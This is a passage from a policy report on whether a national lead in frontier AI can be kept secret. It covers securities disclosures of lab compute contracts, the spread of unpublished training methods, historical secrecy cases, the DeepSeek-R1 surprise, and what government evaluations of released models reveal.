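Another company's filing can disclose a private lab's contracts. SpaceX went public in June 2026. InterCapital's tally of Anthropic's deals drew on SpaceX's registration statement and included payments of up to $45 billion through May 2029 for use of SpaceX's Colossus data centers. Your AI Reference (2026) notes that CNBC reporters also read SpaceX's prospectus for what it disclosed about Anthropic's compute. Anthropic's own filing was still more than four months away.

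Announcements by Anthropic and its suppliers revealed some of the rest. InterCapital lists up to 5 gigawatts of capacity from Amazon over ten years and about 3.5 gigawatts of Google chips between 2027 and 2031. Together these are 50 times the IT power now in use at Huawei's Horinger site. A rival can also learn from the contracts when the capacity should arrive, sometimes before there is anything to photograph.

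Leaving a lab's name out of a disclosure does little to conceal its identity. In June 2025 the cloud company Oracle disclosed a contract that would bring in more than $30 billion a year, without naming the customer. Reporters identified it as OpenAI within weeks because so few companies could sign such a contract. American accounting rules also require a company to report when one customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, though not necessarily who the customer is. Amazon is so large that $10 billion a year from Anthropic would fall below that threshold, but the same contract would make up most of a smaller provider's revenue. A government trying to hide a lab's compute would therefore do better with one huge supplier than with several small ones, but it would still need the chip makers, landlords and lenders to keep quiet.

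### Legal ways to withhold information

The most ordinary exception covers contracts. Under the SEC rules that Deloitte reproduces, registration statements are public, except for material contracts, or parts of them, that the SEC has agreed to keep confidential. For later reports, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nondisclosure of information filed with the Commission and with any exchange* lets a company object in writing to publication. Since 2019, companies have also been allowed to black out some contract terms without asking the SEC first, if the terms are not material and the company normally keeps them private. A company can use these procedures to hide the price of a chip or a delivery schedule, but not a $100 billion commitment, because investors need to know about it and anyone reading the contract can see where terms were removed.

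Classified information has stricter protection. Securities Act Rule 171, in the eCFR's *Disclosure detrimental to the national defense or foreign policy*, forbids a company to put classified information in a registration statement or prospectus. Exchange Act Rule 0-6, in the Code of Federal Regulations' section of the same title, applies the same wording to regular reports and the documents sent to shareholders before a vote. Both work as follows:

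1. The company sends the material to the relevant government agency before filing.
2. The agency states in writing that the material is classified, or that it has yet to decide.
3. The company files that statement in place of the missing material.

The decision therefore belongs to the agency, not to the company or the SEC. But the executive order on classification, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Government Control of Technical Information*, lets an agency classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. A training method that a lab developed with its own money would normally fall outside the order. To classify it, the government would first have to bring the work under a contract or some other form of control.

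Using these rules would also reveal that a lab had something worth classifying, because every reader of its prospectus, including a foreign intelligence service, would see an agency's statement there. Investors look for meaning even in innocent gaps. Anthropic's October filing left third-quarter revenue blank, and some observers concluded that the company was hiding bad results. Mowshowitz thought this unlikely, because 26 days was too little time to prepare figures to the required standard, and Anthropic had already shown investors a figure of $16.8 billion.

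A separate exemption, section 13(b)(3) of the Exchange Act, concerns a company's internal records. In the wording that CustomsMobile reproduces, it protects anyone who cooperates with the head of a federal agency on a national security matter and acts on that official's specific written directive, provided the official has authority from the president. Under a draft held by the SEC Historical Society (1977), each directive expired after a year unless renewed, and the final law kept that limit. President George W. Bush assigned the power to grant that authority to the Director of National Intelligence in the Federal Register's *Assignment of Function Relating to Granting of Authority* (2006).

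The exemption lifts only the duties in paragraph (2) to keep accurate books and maintain internal accounting controls. A company could use it to disguise payments for a secret project in its ledgers, but it would still have to publish regular reports under section 13(a). *Intelligence Czar Can Waive SEC Rules* (Kopecki, 2006) described the exemption more broadly, as a power to excuse listed companies from their usual accounting and disclosure obligations.

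Investors would probably never learn that a company had received such a directive, so the directive would cause less speculation than a classified passage in a prospectus. It would also do less to hide a lead. Even the transfer of authority in 2006 was noticed. *Secrets or lies, and maybe both* (Salon, 2006) recounts that Salon's staff came across the memorandum on the White House website.

### The comparison with defence contractors

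A listed company can still keep a national secret, as defence contractors routinely do. Lockheed Martin sells shares to the public and builds classified equipment. In July 2025 it reported a loss of $950 million on a classified programme in its aeronautics division, without revealing what the programme was. Foreign governments learned from this that a large secret project existed and was in trouble.

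The arrangement works because the customer is the government, which knows what it is buying and pays for it, so shareholders can judge the contract without understanding the product. Lockheed also has many other programmes, so it can report the secret one as part of a larger total.

A lab could keep its methods secret in much the same way. Investors put $81.3 billion into Anthropic's offering even though the prospectus contained no training recipe. A lab could probably also run a classified project for the government while still selling its other models. The costs might go unnoticed in a research budget of several billion dollars a quarter, unless the project grew large enough to need new contracts for compute.

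The comparison with Lockheed fails when the secret is the capability of the lab's main product. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by usage, and Kahn notes that many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. If the government stopped the company from selling its best models, those customers could move to a competitor. Anthropic would still owe its non-cancellable contract commitments, about $441 billion by Tully's figures, and would have to explain the fall in revenue to its shareholders. The government would have to become the lab's main customer to put it in Lockheed's position, replacing revenue that had reached $11.6 billion a quarter by mid-2026.

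A lab could instead keep selling older models and hold back its best one. Labs already do this for months at a time before a release, and investors accept it. But with a longer delay, the lab would lose customers unless its American competitors held back too, so the government would have to impose the same delay on all of them.

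## Algorithms and training data: how unpublished methods spread

Satellite images and securities filings can show how much compute a lab has, but they reveal almost nothing about its methods. Methods are still hard to keep secret because some of the most valuable ones are short enough to remember and other researchers can find them independently.

In 2022, DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling rule for dividing a training budget between model size and amount of text. The compute that a training run needs is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of text, so a lab with a fixed budget must choose between a larger model and more text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers had recommended spending most of any extra compute on size. With 100 times the compute, a lab following their formula would train a model about 29 times larger on 3.5 times as much text. DeepMind found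 that model size and the amount of text should each grow tenfold.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) estimates that the correction, which can be stated in one sentence, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 scales, assuming that labs had been following the old advice. With effective compute growing fifteenfold a year, that reduction equals almost six months of progress.

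Anyone who trained enough models of different sizes could have found the same rule. Labs also start from the same literature and run into the same obstacles, so several may be close to an answer at once. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that simultaneous discovery is the normal pattern in science.

Some ideas are harder to rediscover than others. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, made language models forget well-known algorithms and then asked the models to reinvent them. The models failed on nearly half, and the algorithms they did reinvent tended to have a simple structure or core idea. If human researchers are similar, the simple ideas that are easiest to leak are also the easiest to rediscover.

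Even if nobody steals a method or takes it to a new employer, a rival can learn it from a publication, work it out from hints or discover it independently.

### From open papers to withheld methods

Frontier labs used to publish their main advances. Google researchers described the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, in a 2017 paper. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, design and mix of training text. But in March 2023, OpenAI left the size, hardware, data and training method out of its report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. In September 2024 the company released o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI explained the general idea but hid the model's raw reasoning from users.

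DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) also became more restrictive. By April 2025 it was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, according to a Financial Times report reproduced in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One of its researchers could not imagine the company releasing the Transformer work today. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). A six-month embargo would cover most of a national lead of eight or nine months.

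Conference papers show a similar change. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) examined five AI conferences up to 2024 and found that the share of empirical papers with an industry author had fallen since peaking between 2018 and 2021. Industry papers document their work more thoroughly than before, perhaps because companies now mostly release academic-style research. Labs also keep some of their safety research internal, according to *On closed-door AI safety research*.

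Firms based in China have consistently published more papers than American ones, according to a preprint described in an article that Roughly Daily reposted in summer 2026. Many Chinese labs also release their models' weights. In July 2026 the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Commentators in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* interpreted a speech by Xi Jinping as strong support for keeping AI open. Chinese labs could still become less open, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) noted in April that Alibaba was leaning towards closed releases.

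For now, American labs can read what Chinese labs publish while sharing much less themselves, which helps preserve the American lead. But methods that have already been published cannot be made secret again. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) lists 17 innovations used in the pre-training of DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model. DeepSeek developed only five of them. Even five may overstate its share, because developers tend to cite their own work.

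### What a hint is worth

A hint saves a rival time by narrowing its search. Suppose a lab has ten equally promising ideas, only one of which works, and needs a month to test each. It will find the right one after 5.5 months on average. If the behaviour of a competitor's product rules out eight of the ideas, the average falls to 1.5 months, although the lab has learned nothing about how to make the idea work.

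The release of o1 gave several hints of this kind. Users could see that the model took longer over hard questions, and OpenAI published a chart showing that accuracy rose with thinking time. Epoch AI recounts that several labs produced reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. It compares this to the four-minute mile, where one runner's success showed others that the effort can pay off.

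DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a clearer example because the people who copied it had far fewer resources. DeepMind demonstrated the system in late 2020 but at first gave only an outline of how it worked. According to Epoch, a small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months.

Job adverts also give hints about labs' unpublished methods. In January 2026 Barber and Denain published a study of the market for training tasks, based on interviews with 18 people at labs and their suppliers. They cite adverts by xAI and Anthropic as evidence that both companies were building such tasks themselves.

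*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) concludes from the o1 episode that restricting ideas would be unlikely to work for long. But the episode is weaker evidence for the role of hints than it seems. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), a study by the industry analysts SemiAnalysis, points out that every major lab was already publishing research on longer thinking times by mid-2024. Some would probably have built a reasoning model soon even if OpenAI had released nothing.

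### How long an unpublished method stays exclusive

Nobody has directly measured how quickly unpublished methods spread, because outsiders rarely know when a lab first got a method working. Cloutier and colleagues offer the nearest substitute. They divided the recent history of language models into three eras, each of which began when a closed lab made an advance that others then copied. For each era, they measured how long an open-weight model took to match the first closed one on the tests that mattered at the time.

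Chinese models took 8.5 months to catch up in reasoning, measured from o1's release to an updated DeepSeek-R1 in May 2025. In agents, which carry out long tasks using software tools, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5. Another Chinese model took six months to pass GPT-5.2, OpenAI's flagship at the time. The catch-up time roughly halved from each era to the next. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at a similar four months.

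These figures probably understate how long a method stays exclusive, because they start at the model's release, when the lab may already have had the method for some time. GPT-4, for example, finished training 218 days before the public could use it. A rival can also match a score without learning the method, through distillation or by training on tasks that resemble the test. SemiAnalysis itself still prefers Anthropic's Fable 5 for daily work, although Kimi K3 scores higher on its tests. Three eras are also too few to establish a trend.

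The value of an exclusive method also depends on how fast everyone else's methods are improving, and estimates of that vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three sources whose estimates are close to the threefold yearly saving in compute cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the research nonprofit MIRI, estimates 16- to 60-fold for matching a capability level that someone else has already reached.

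Aschenbrenner thought that secret methods could be worth at least ten times as much compute. How long it would take a rival to make up a tenfold advantage through its own improvements depends on which rate is right:

| Yearly improvement in methods | Time to make up a tenfold advantage |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months |
| 10-fold | 12 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months |

Fast progress therefore makes secrets more valuable to hold and quicker to expire.

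Some methods would also give a smaller efficiency gain to a rival that learned of them but had only a fraction of the leader's chips. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs, the older networks that Transformers replaced, at a range of small scales. According to Epoch AI's summary, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM in a run of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16.

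Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 2023 scales and attribute 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. The extrapolation is bold, since none of their experiments exceeded about 10^18 FLOP and the largest runs it covers used about 100,000 times as much. If it is right, a few ideas account for most of the progress. Google's researchers published both the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. There is no public record of a lab keeping an advance as large as the Transformer to itself, so nobody knows how long such an advance would stay exclusive.

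### Training data and the companies that sell it

Part of what looks like algorithmic progress may be better data. Beren Millidge argues this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), mostly from experience and without detailed evidence. Epoch finds the argument plausible. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, the later model would be about a million times as efficient, but their designs don't differ nearly enough to explain a gain that large.

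Unlike an algorithm, a set of millions of training examples is too large for anyone to memorise, but labs often buy this data from outsiders.

Public text gives no lab much of an advantage, because every lab can collect the same web pages. Labs keep private how they filter these pages and in what proportions they mix the sources. The more valuable material is now the tasks that experts write and the environments in which models practise them during reinforcement learning. An environment might be a copy of a spreadsheet program, and a task might be to summarise sales by region, with an automatic grader to check the answer.

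More than 35 companies have formed to sell environments, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*. Barber and Denain's interviewees said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000, while a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. Suppliers may sell the same material to several labs. Two founders said an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much.

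A lab could afford exclusive rights. In 2025 Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. If all of that had been for shared material, exclusive rights would have raised the bill to $4–5 billion, still much less than the $9.7 billion Anthropic spent on research computing in the first half of 2026. But an exclusive contract covers only the tasks. The supplier's staff also learn which skills a lab wants and what kind of grader works, and they may use that knowledge for the next customer.

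The risk of sharing suppliers became obvious in spring 2026, when hackers breached Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the attack began with malicious code hidden in LiteLLM, a free tool that developers use to connect software to AI services. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data, including source code and database records. Unconfirmed reports suggested that the data also included customers' datasets and details of their secret projects. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI and Anthropic investigated, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

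However much the hackers took, several leading American labs had entrusted material to the same supplier, and none of them controlled its security. Some labs now build more environments themselves, partly to keep their priorities confidential. They can also train on records of how customers use their products, or on examples written by their unreleased models. These sources need no outside supplier, so they are probably the easiest training data to keep secret.

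### The attempt to stop publishing on fission

Physicists faced the same question in 1939, shortly after the discovery that uranium atoms could split. Experiments at Columbia University suggested that each split released at least two neutrons, enough in principle to split more atoms and sustain a chain reaction. Leo Szilard and Edward Teller wanted to continue the research but keep the results from Nazi Germany. As Aschenbrenner recounts in Situational Awareness, drawing on Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb, they tried to persuade Niels Bohr that secrecy was necessary. Bohr objected to secrecy on principle, and he also believed that nobody would ever manage to produce nuclear energy.

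The first attempt failed because it needed everyone's consent. Szilard had also appealed to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, whose group was doing similar experiments. Joliot-Curie refused and published that spring, and the Americans then published too. In April 1939, physicists in Germany wrote to their government about the possible uses of uranium.

Secrecy worked better for a narrower result, Enrico Fermi's measurement of how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons. In autumn 1940 Fermi found that graphite could be used to slow neutrons down in a reactor. Szilard asked him to withhold the measurement. Fermi angrily called the idea absurd but eventually agreed. A few months later Walther Bothe in Heidelberg made the same measurement, wrongly concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons, and had no American figure to check against. The Germans turned to heavy water, which was much scarcer.

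Aschenbrenner's view that this mistake doomed the German bomb effort is probably too strong. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, had pointed out that impurities could explain Bothe's result, and some historians think the army chose heavy water because very pure graphite looked too expensive. The Germans also committed far less money and labour to the bomb than the Americans. Still, the episode shows how withholding a detail can help even after the main idea is public, because it may leave a rival with an error it cannot detect. By then American journals were holding back fission papers, and Soviet physicists eventually noticed they were missing.

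### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, kept a mathematical idea secret for more than two decades but had exclusive use of it for only a few years. In 1970 James Ellis, who worked there, showed that two people could in principle exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. The recipient would publish one key for locking messages and keep another for unlocking them. Ellis had no practical way to do this.

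Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had just joined the agency, found one in 1973. His method works because multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product is extremely hard. He reportedly worked it out at home in one evening without writing anything down, because the rules did not allow him to take secret work home. His colleague Malcolm Williamson found a second method in 1974.

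American academics knew nothing of this. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, along with a method equivalent to Williamson's. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found essentially the same method as Cocks. GCHQ acknowledged its own work only in December 1997.

In the earlier formula, T for Cocks's method was 24 years and D was less than four, so near-perfect security protected the method for under four years. Only a handful of people outside government worked on the problem in the 1970s, but thousands now work on frontier AI. D is therefore likely to be shorter for a comparable idea in AI.

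But some secrets last much longer. In 1974 researchers at IBM discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers, now known as differential cryptanalysis, and kept it quiet at the request of the US National Security Agency. Academics did not publish it until 1990. The historical record may also make secrecy look less effective than it is, because it leaves out methods that nobody has rediscovered or declassified.

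### The parts of a method that are hard to copy

The case for concealment is stronger for the details of a method than for its main idea. A lab that knows reinforcement learning improves reasoning may still not know which tasks to use, how to grade them, when to stop, or which plausible variants waste months of computing. Some of this is written down in code and records of failed experiments. The rest is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing the work and find hard to put into words.

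In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories trying to build a new type of laser. The design was public, but no laboratory succeeded from published papers alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser.

Something similar seems to hold for AI labs, judging by their budgets. Epoch points out that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would not need to do if they could learn what works from papers and hints. Even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would still have to train a model, which might take three months. Mertens and colleagues found that a single company can produce two models whose compute efficiency differs more than fortyfold. Part of that difference comes from building the models for different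 purposes, but it also suggests that even a lab using its own methods does not get the same result every time.

Secrecy can also slow a rival by hiding the best current version of a method. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) models how the best solutions improve over time. In its model, people who can see the best current solution can make small improvements to it, while everyone else has to surpass it without seeing it. The model also predicts that openness speeds up progress at the frontier, so American labs that hide their work from one another may be slowing their own country down as well.

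The weakness in this argument is that a rival can use any recipe that works, not just the leader's, and may prefer one suited to its own chips and budget. Failed experiments slow it down, but they also give its staff the tacit knowledge they lacked. Keeping the details secret is therefore likely to protect a lead for longer than keeping the main idea secret, perhaps by several months, though nobody has measured the difference.

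*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that proprietary methods and data could slow the spread of AI capability considerably, but that others will still catch up in the long run unless shared progress stops altogether. American secrecy alone cannot stop that progress, because Chinese labs now publish much of the shared work.

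## DeepSeek-R1: a surprise that had been published

A rival can fail to notice even what a lab has published. On January 27, 2025, Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, more than any company had ever lost in a day, according to *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). The cause was R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese lab DeepSeek had released a week earlier. Since May 2024, DeepSeek had been publishing papers, prices and test scores that pointed towards such a model. American labs were still ahead, but Washington and Wall Street had not realised how short the labs' lead had become.

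### Eight months of public evidence

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that had stockpiled 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. In May 2024 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V2 with open weights and a paper describing its design. According to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, an annotated translation of an interview with the founder, Liang Wenfeng, the paper attracted attention partly because the model's new version of the Transformer's attention mechanism needed only 5–13% of the usual memory. The model also cost about a seventieth as much to run as GPT-4 Turbo. Within days, larger Chinese companies began cutting their own prices.

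On November 20, about two months after OpenAI released o1, DeepSeek (2024) released a preview of R1. It claimed that the preview matched an early version of o1 on two sets of mathematics problems, and it promised open weights. Its announcement, like OpenAI's, included a chart of accuracy rising with thinking time. Users could read the model's reasoning, which they could not do with o1. An American newsletter reported the model's name and the plan to release it openly in *DeepSeek Takes On OpenAI, Robots Fold Laundry*.

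The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) followed in December and described the general model from which DeepSeek built R1. It gave the number of chips used (2,048 of Nvidia's H800s), the hours they ran and what those hours would cost to rent. It also disclosed that V3 had learned some of its reasoning from an R1 model, so a careful reader could tell before the new year that R1 was good enough to help train other models.

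Such a reader could also work out the size of the training run. V3 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token, or fragment of text, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

DeepSeek (2025) released R1 itself on January 20, under a licence that let anyone use it commercially or distil it. The accompanying paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gave the public a method for training a model comparable to o1. For each question with a checkable answer, the model produced 16 attempts, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average. A first version trained only this way improved its accuracy on a mathematics competition for American school students from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also learned to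 think for longer and check its own work without being shown how.

Nvidia's shares fell by 17% the following Monday. By then the cost figures had been public for a month. The main change since R1's release was that DeepSeek's free app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's American App Store, as Fortune (2025) reported. In the Senate that Monday, the Democratic leader spoke of "today's announcement from China" (Schumer, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

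### Who had noticed, and what surprised the others

Many specialists already knew about DeepSeek. According to ChinaTalk, the chief analyst at SemiAnalysis thought the V2 paper might be the best of the year. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted that Chinese models would become as much of a force as Chinese drones and electric cars. Before the January release, ChinaTalk called DeepSeek "the Chinese AI lab to watch." The general press had noticed too. Institutional Investor's *Why DeepSeek's Models Blindsided U.S. Tech Illuminati and Market Whizzes* quotes a Bloomberg columnist who wrote in mid-2024 about a DeepSeek coding model built at a fraction of the usual cost.

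But senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, as did many leading AI developers, according to *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. Some people in the Pentagon had reportedly been using DeepSeek's chatbot since autumn 2024, so at least part of the government knew it existed.

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, told Congress he was surprised by how fast China had caught up (*Adam Thierer Testimony*, 2025). OpenAI was surprised that a Chinese lab had caught up first, according to Katrina Mulligan, who handled the company's relations with the military and intelligence agencies (The Washington Times, 2025). Before releasing o1, her team had told senior officials, including some on the National Security Council, that OpenAI was four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek caught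 up about five months later, which matched the forecast, but OpenAI had expected the first to catch up to be another American lab.

Investors worried mainly that the industry might be overspending on data centers if a good model needed far fewer chips than they had assumed. DeepSeek had announced the open release in November, so it should not have surprised anyone. But it made the news harder to dismiss, because anyone could download the model and test it.

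### The cost of one training run

Newspapers and politicians repeated that DeepSeek had built its model for less than $6 million. The figure was real but covered only the final training run of V3. A later version of the R1 paper gave the cost of turning V3 into R1. In both papers, DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour for each H800.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
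| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| R1: further training on top of V3 | 147,000 | $0.294 million |

The V3 stages add up to $5.576 million. Just below that total, the V3 report warned that it excluded earlier research and experiments. The total also excluded salaries and the price of buying the chips. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis guessed that DeepSeek had access to more than 50,000 chips of the H800's generation. Renting 50,000 for a year at $2 an hour would cost $876 million, over 150 times the famous figure. Patel's number was only a guess, but it gives an idea of how much the cost of one training run leaves out.

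Some people misread the figures in the other direction. In The Cipher Brief's *Inside China's DeepSeek AI Miracle*, Chip Usher, an intelligence specialist at a Washington think tank, said that DeepSeek had used about 50,000 H800s, while the report gives 2,048. An opinion article, GovCIO Media's *The DeepSeek Saga Analyzed as a Cognitive Weapon*, treated the $6 million claim as deliberate manipulation. The report prints the exclusions next to the total, which is hard to reconcile with that accusation.

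American secrecy contributed to the confusion, as Lennart Heim, then at RAND, said in an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *RAND researcher on DeepSeek's real lesson, export control failures* (2025). American labs kept their training costs private, so people compared DeepSeek's figure with Sam Altman's statement that GPT-4 had cost $100 million, although the two measured different things. With better figures for American training runs, investors could have judged how unusual V3 was.

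Much of the saving came from ordinary progress. V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4. If better methods cut the compute needed to a third each year, as in an estimate cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a lab could by then have matched GPT-4 with about a seventh of its compute. V3 used about a sixth but performed more like the newer GPT-4o, so DeepSeek was somewhat ahead of the trend.

V3 looks more exceptional when compared with a more recent model. Fist (2025), in *Written Testimony of Tim Fist*, told Congress that V3 roughly matched Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had reportedly finished training eight months earlier, and that it had cost about a tenth as much as equivalent American models. The threefold trend would only have halved the cost over eight months. But the tenfold saving is less certain than DeepSeek's own figures because it depends on estimates of what American labs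 spent.

### Why the evidence did not become a warning

The simplest explanation is that the officials and investors who were later surprised had not read the papers. Language was part of the problem, since Liang's interview appeared in Chinese in July 2024 and ChinaTalk translated it only after the R1 preview in November. But the papers were in English, and prominent people in American AI had praised them.

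Distrust of Chinese claims explains the reaction better than it explains the earlier silence. Two days after the market fell, Bloomberg Government's *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025) quoted Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, asking whether DeepSeek was as powerful as it said. Senator John Cornyn passed on a suggestion that China might be lying. It was reasonable to doubt the cost, because outsiders could not check DeepSeek's accounts, but doubts about capability were easier to settle because V3's weights had been available for a month.

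Many people in Washington also assumed that export controls had kept China well behind. CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* argues that R1 called this assumption into question. The controls did hurt DeepSeek. Liang told his interviewer that money had never been the problem, but bans on advanced chips were. But the controls were also weaker than they looked. According to Heim, regulators set the wrong threshold for the speed of connections between chips in 2022, knew within a month, and took a year to fix it. Meanwhile, Nvidia designed chips that complied with the rule and kept much of the restricted performance. DeepSeek's H800s were legal exports from that period, so the existence of controls was not proof of a long lead.

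Fist mostly blames the government's lack of technical staff. He told Congress that DeepSeek "caught Washington off guard" even though its research was public and its use of American chips was known. He proposed a dedicated team to predict what unreleased foreign models could do. The Cipher Brief's article adds that intelligence officers had to go through a lot of bureaucracy before they could talk to American companies, because their agencies treated such conversations as intelligence collection.

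This explanation fits the government best. Pentagon staff had used the chatbot, OpenAI had briefed officials on the length of its lead and SemiAnalysis had studied the papers, but apparently it was nobody's job to combine this evidence. The explanation does not show why investors were surprised, since they could have made a fortune by combining the evidence themselves and selling Nvidia's shares a week earlier. They probably had the evidence but underrated it because they believed that better AI would always need more chips. People who blame a lack of staff also tend to want more funding for such work. Usher's think tank, for example, had been campaigning for more intelligence work on foreign technology.

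It is harder to say whether American intelligence agencies failed. Usher guessed from the public reaction that they had not identified DeepSeek as being close to a breakthrough, but he had not seen their reports. The Cipher Brief's article admits that secrecy makes it difficult to know. The first weeks of the COVID-19 outbreak are a better-documented precedent. Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee reviewed classified reports from that period and found that the most useful early warnings had come from sources such as public reporting, diplomatic cables and medical experts, and that spies had added little, according to Fortune (2023).

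Specialists reply that there was not much to warn about. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), a paper from Britain's Alan Turing Institute, traces V3's basic design to work that Google published in 2020 and concludes that it was not a complete surprise, though it acknowledges the benefit of hindsight. Fist thought comparisons with Sputnik were misleading because DeepSeek's best work was about eight months behind the American frontier, close to the nine months that Ahmed gives as an upper estimate today. But the size of the reaction shows that the specialists' view had not reached policymakers or investors.

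### Obscurity as a form of concealment

Much of Washington missed DeepSeek's progress, although the company was not trying to hide it. DeepSeek had no outside investors to brief, no popular app before January and a founder who seldom gave interviews. A government that wanted to hide a lead might find such obscurity attractive, since it requires no clearances or guards and does not suggest that there is something to hide.

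Obscurity did little to protect the method, however, because the people best able to copy DeepSeek's work, engineers at other labs, were reading it. ChinaTalk reports that Andrew Carr, a former OpenAI employee, had applied V2's training setup to his own models. Officials and investors could not have copied the method, but they lacked an accurate idea of how advanced China's AI was.

It also ended within about a week, and then everything DeepSeek had published became evidence about the company. Researchers at the Hoover Institution, including the intelligence scholar Amy Zegart, used the author lists of its five papers to trace where its staff had studied and worked. More than half had never left China to study or work. A lab that had kept its papers secret would have given a newly curious rival much less information.

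American frontier labs could hardly go unnoticed in the same way, because their products are famous and Anthropic now reports to shareholders every quarter. An unknown company or a small team inside a large one might stay obscure for a while, but probably not after releasing a product that millions of people wanted.

The US government now follows Chinese AI more closely. By June 2025, it had concluded that DeepSeek was supporting the Chinese military and had tried to obtain restricted chips through shell companies, a senior State Department official told Reuters (OODA Loop, *DeepSeek aids China's military and evaded export controls, US official says*). CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and other investigators in Congress released a joint report, with a classified annex, on Chinese open-weight models, the extraction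 of abilities from American models and Chinese state support. The report still found much of the American use of Chinese models hard to track.

The government may also still be slow. *Red Lines*, a 2026 report by the Center for a New American Security that Huxiu (2026) published in Chinese translation, urges the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release. If that deadline had applied in January 2025, officials would have had an assessment of R1 four days before the market fell.

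## What released models reveal

Officials could have assessed R1 within 72 hours because anyone could download it. Most American models are almost as easy to test. Outsiders can't get the weights of GPT or Claude, but with a paid account they can give the model nearly any task. The tasks a released model solves show outsiders the minimum its developer can build.

How close the bound comes to the model's real ability depends partly on the tester. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai, the Beijing company once called Zhipu AI, supplies for mathematics problems. Without it, the scores were 5–10% lower. A foreign tester of American models would also run into filters that block requests for help with hacking. CAISI tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with such filters off, which a Chinese lab probably could not arrange.

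Chinese labs can use CAISI's report, a US government document, to gauge the capability of a model they could not buy. The report includes scores for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected partners in April 2026. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57% and GPT-5.5 scored 41%.

### Prices, speed and system cards

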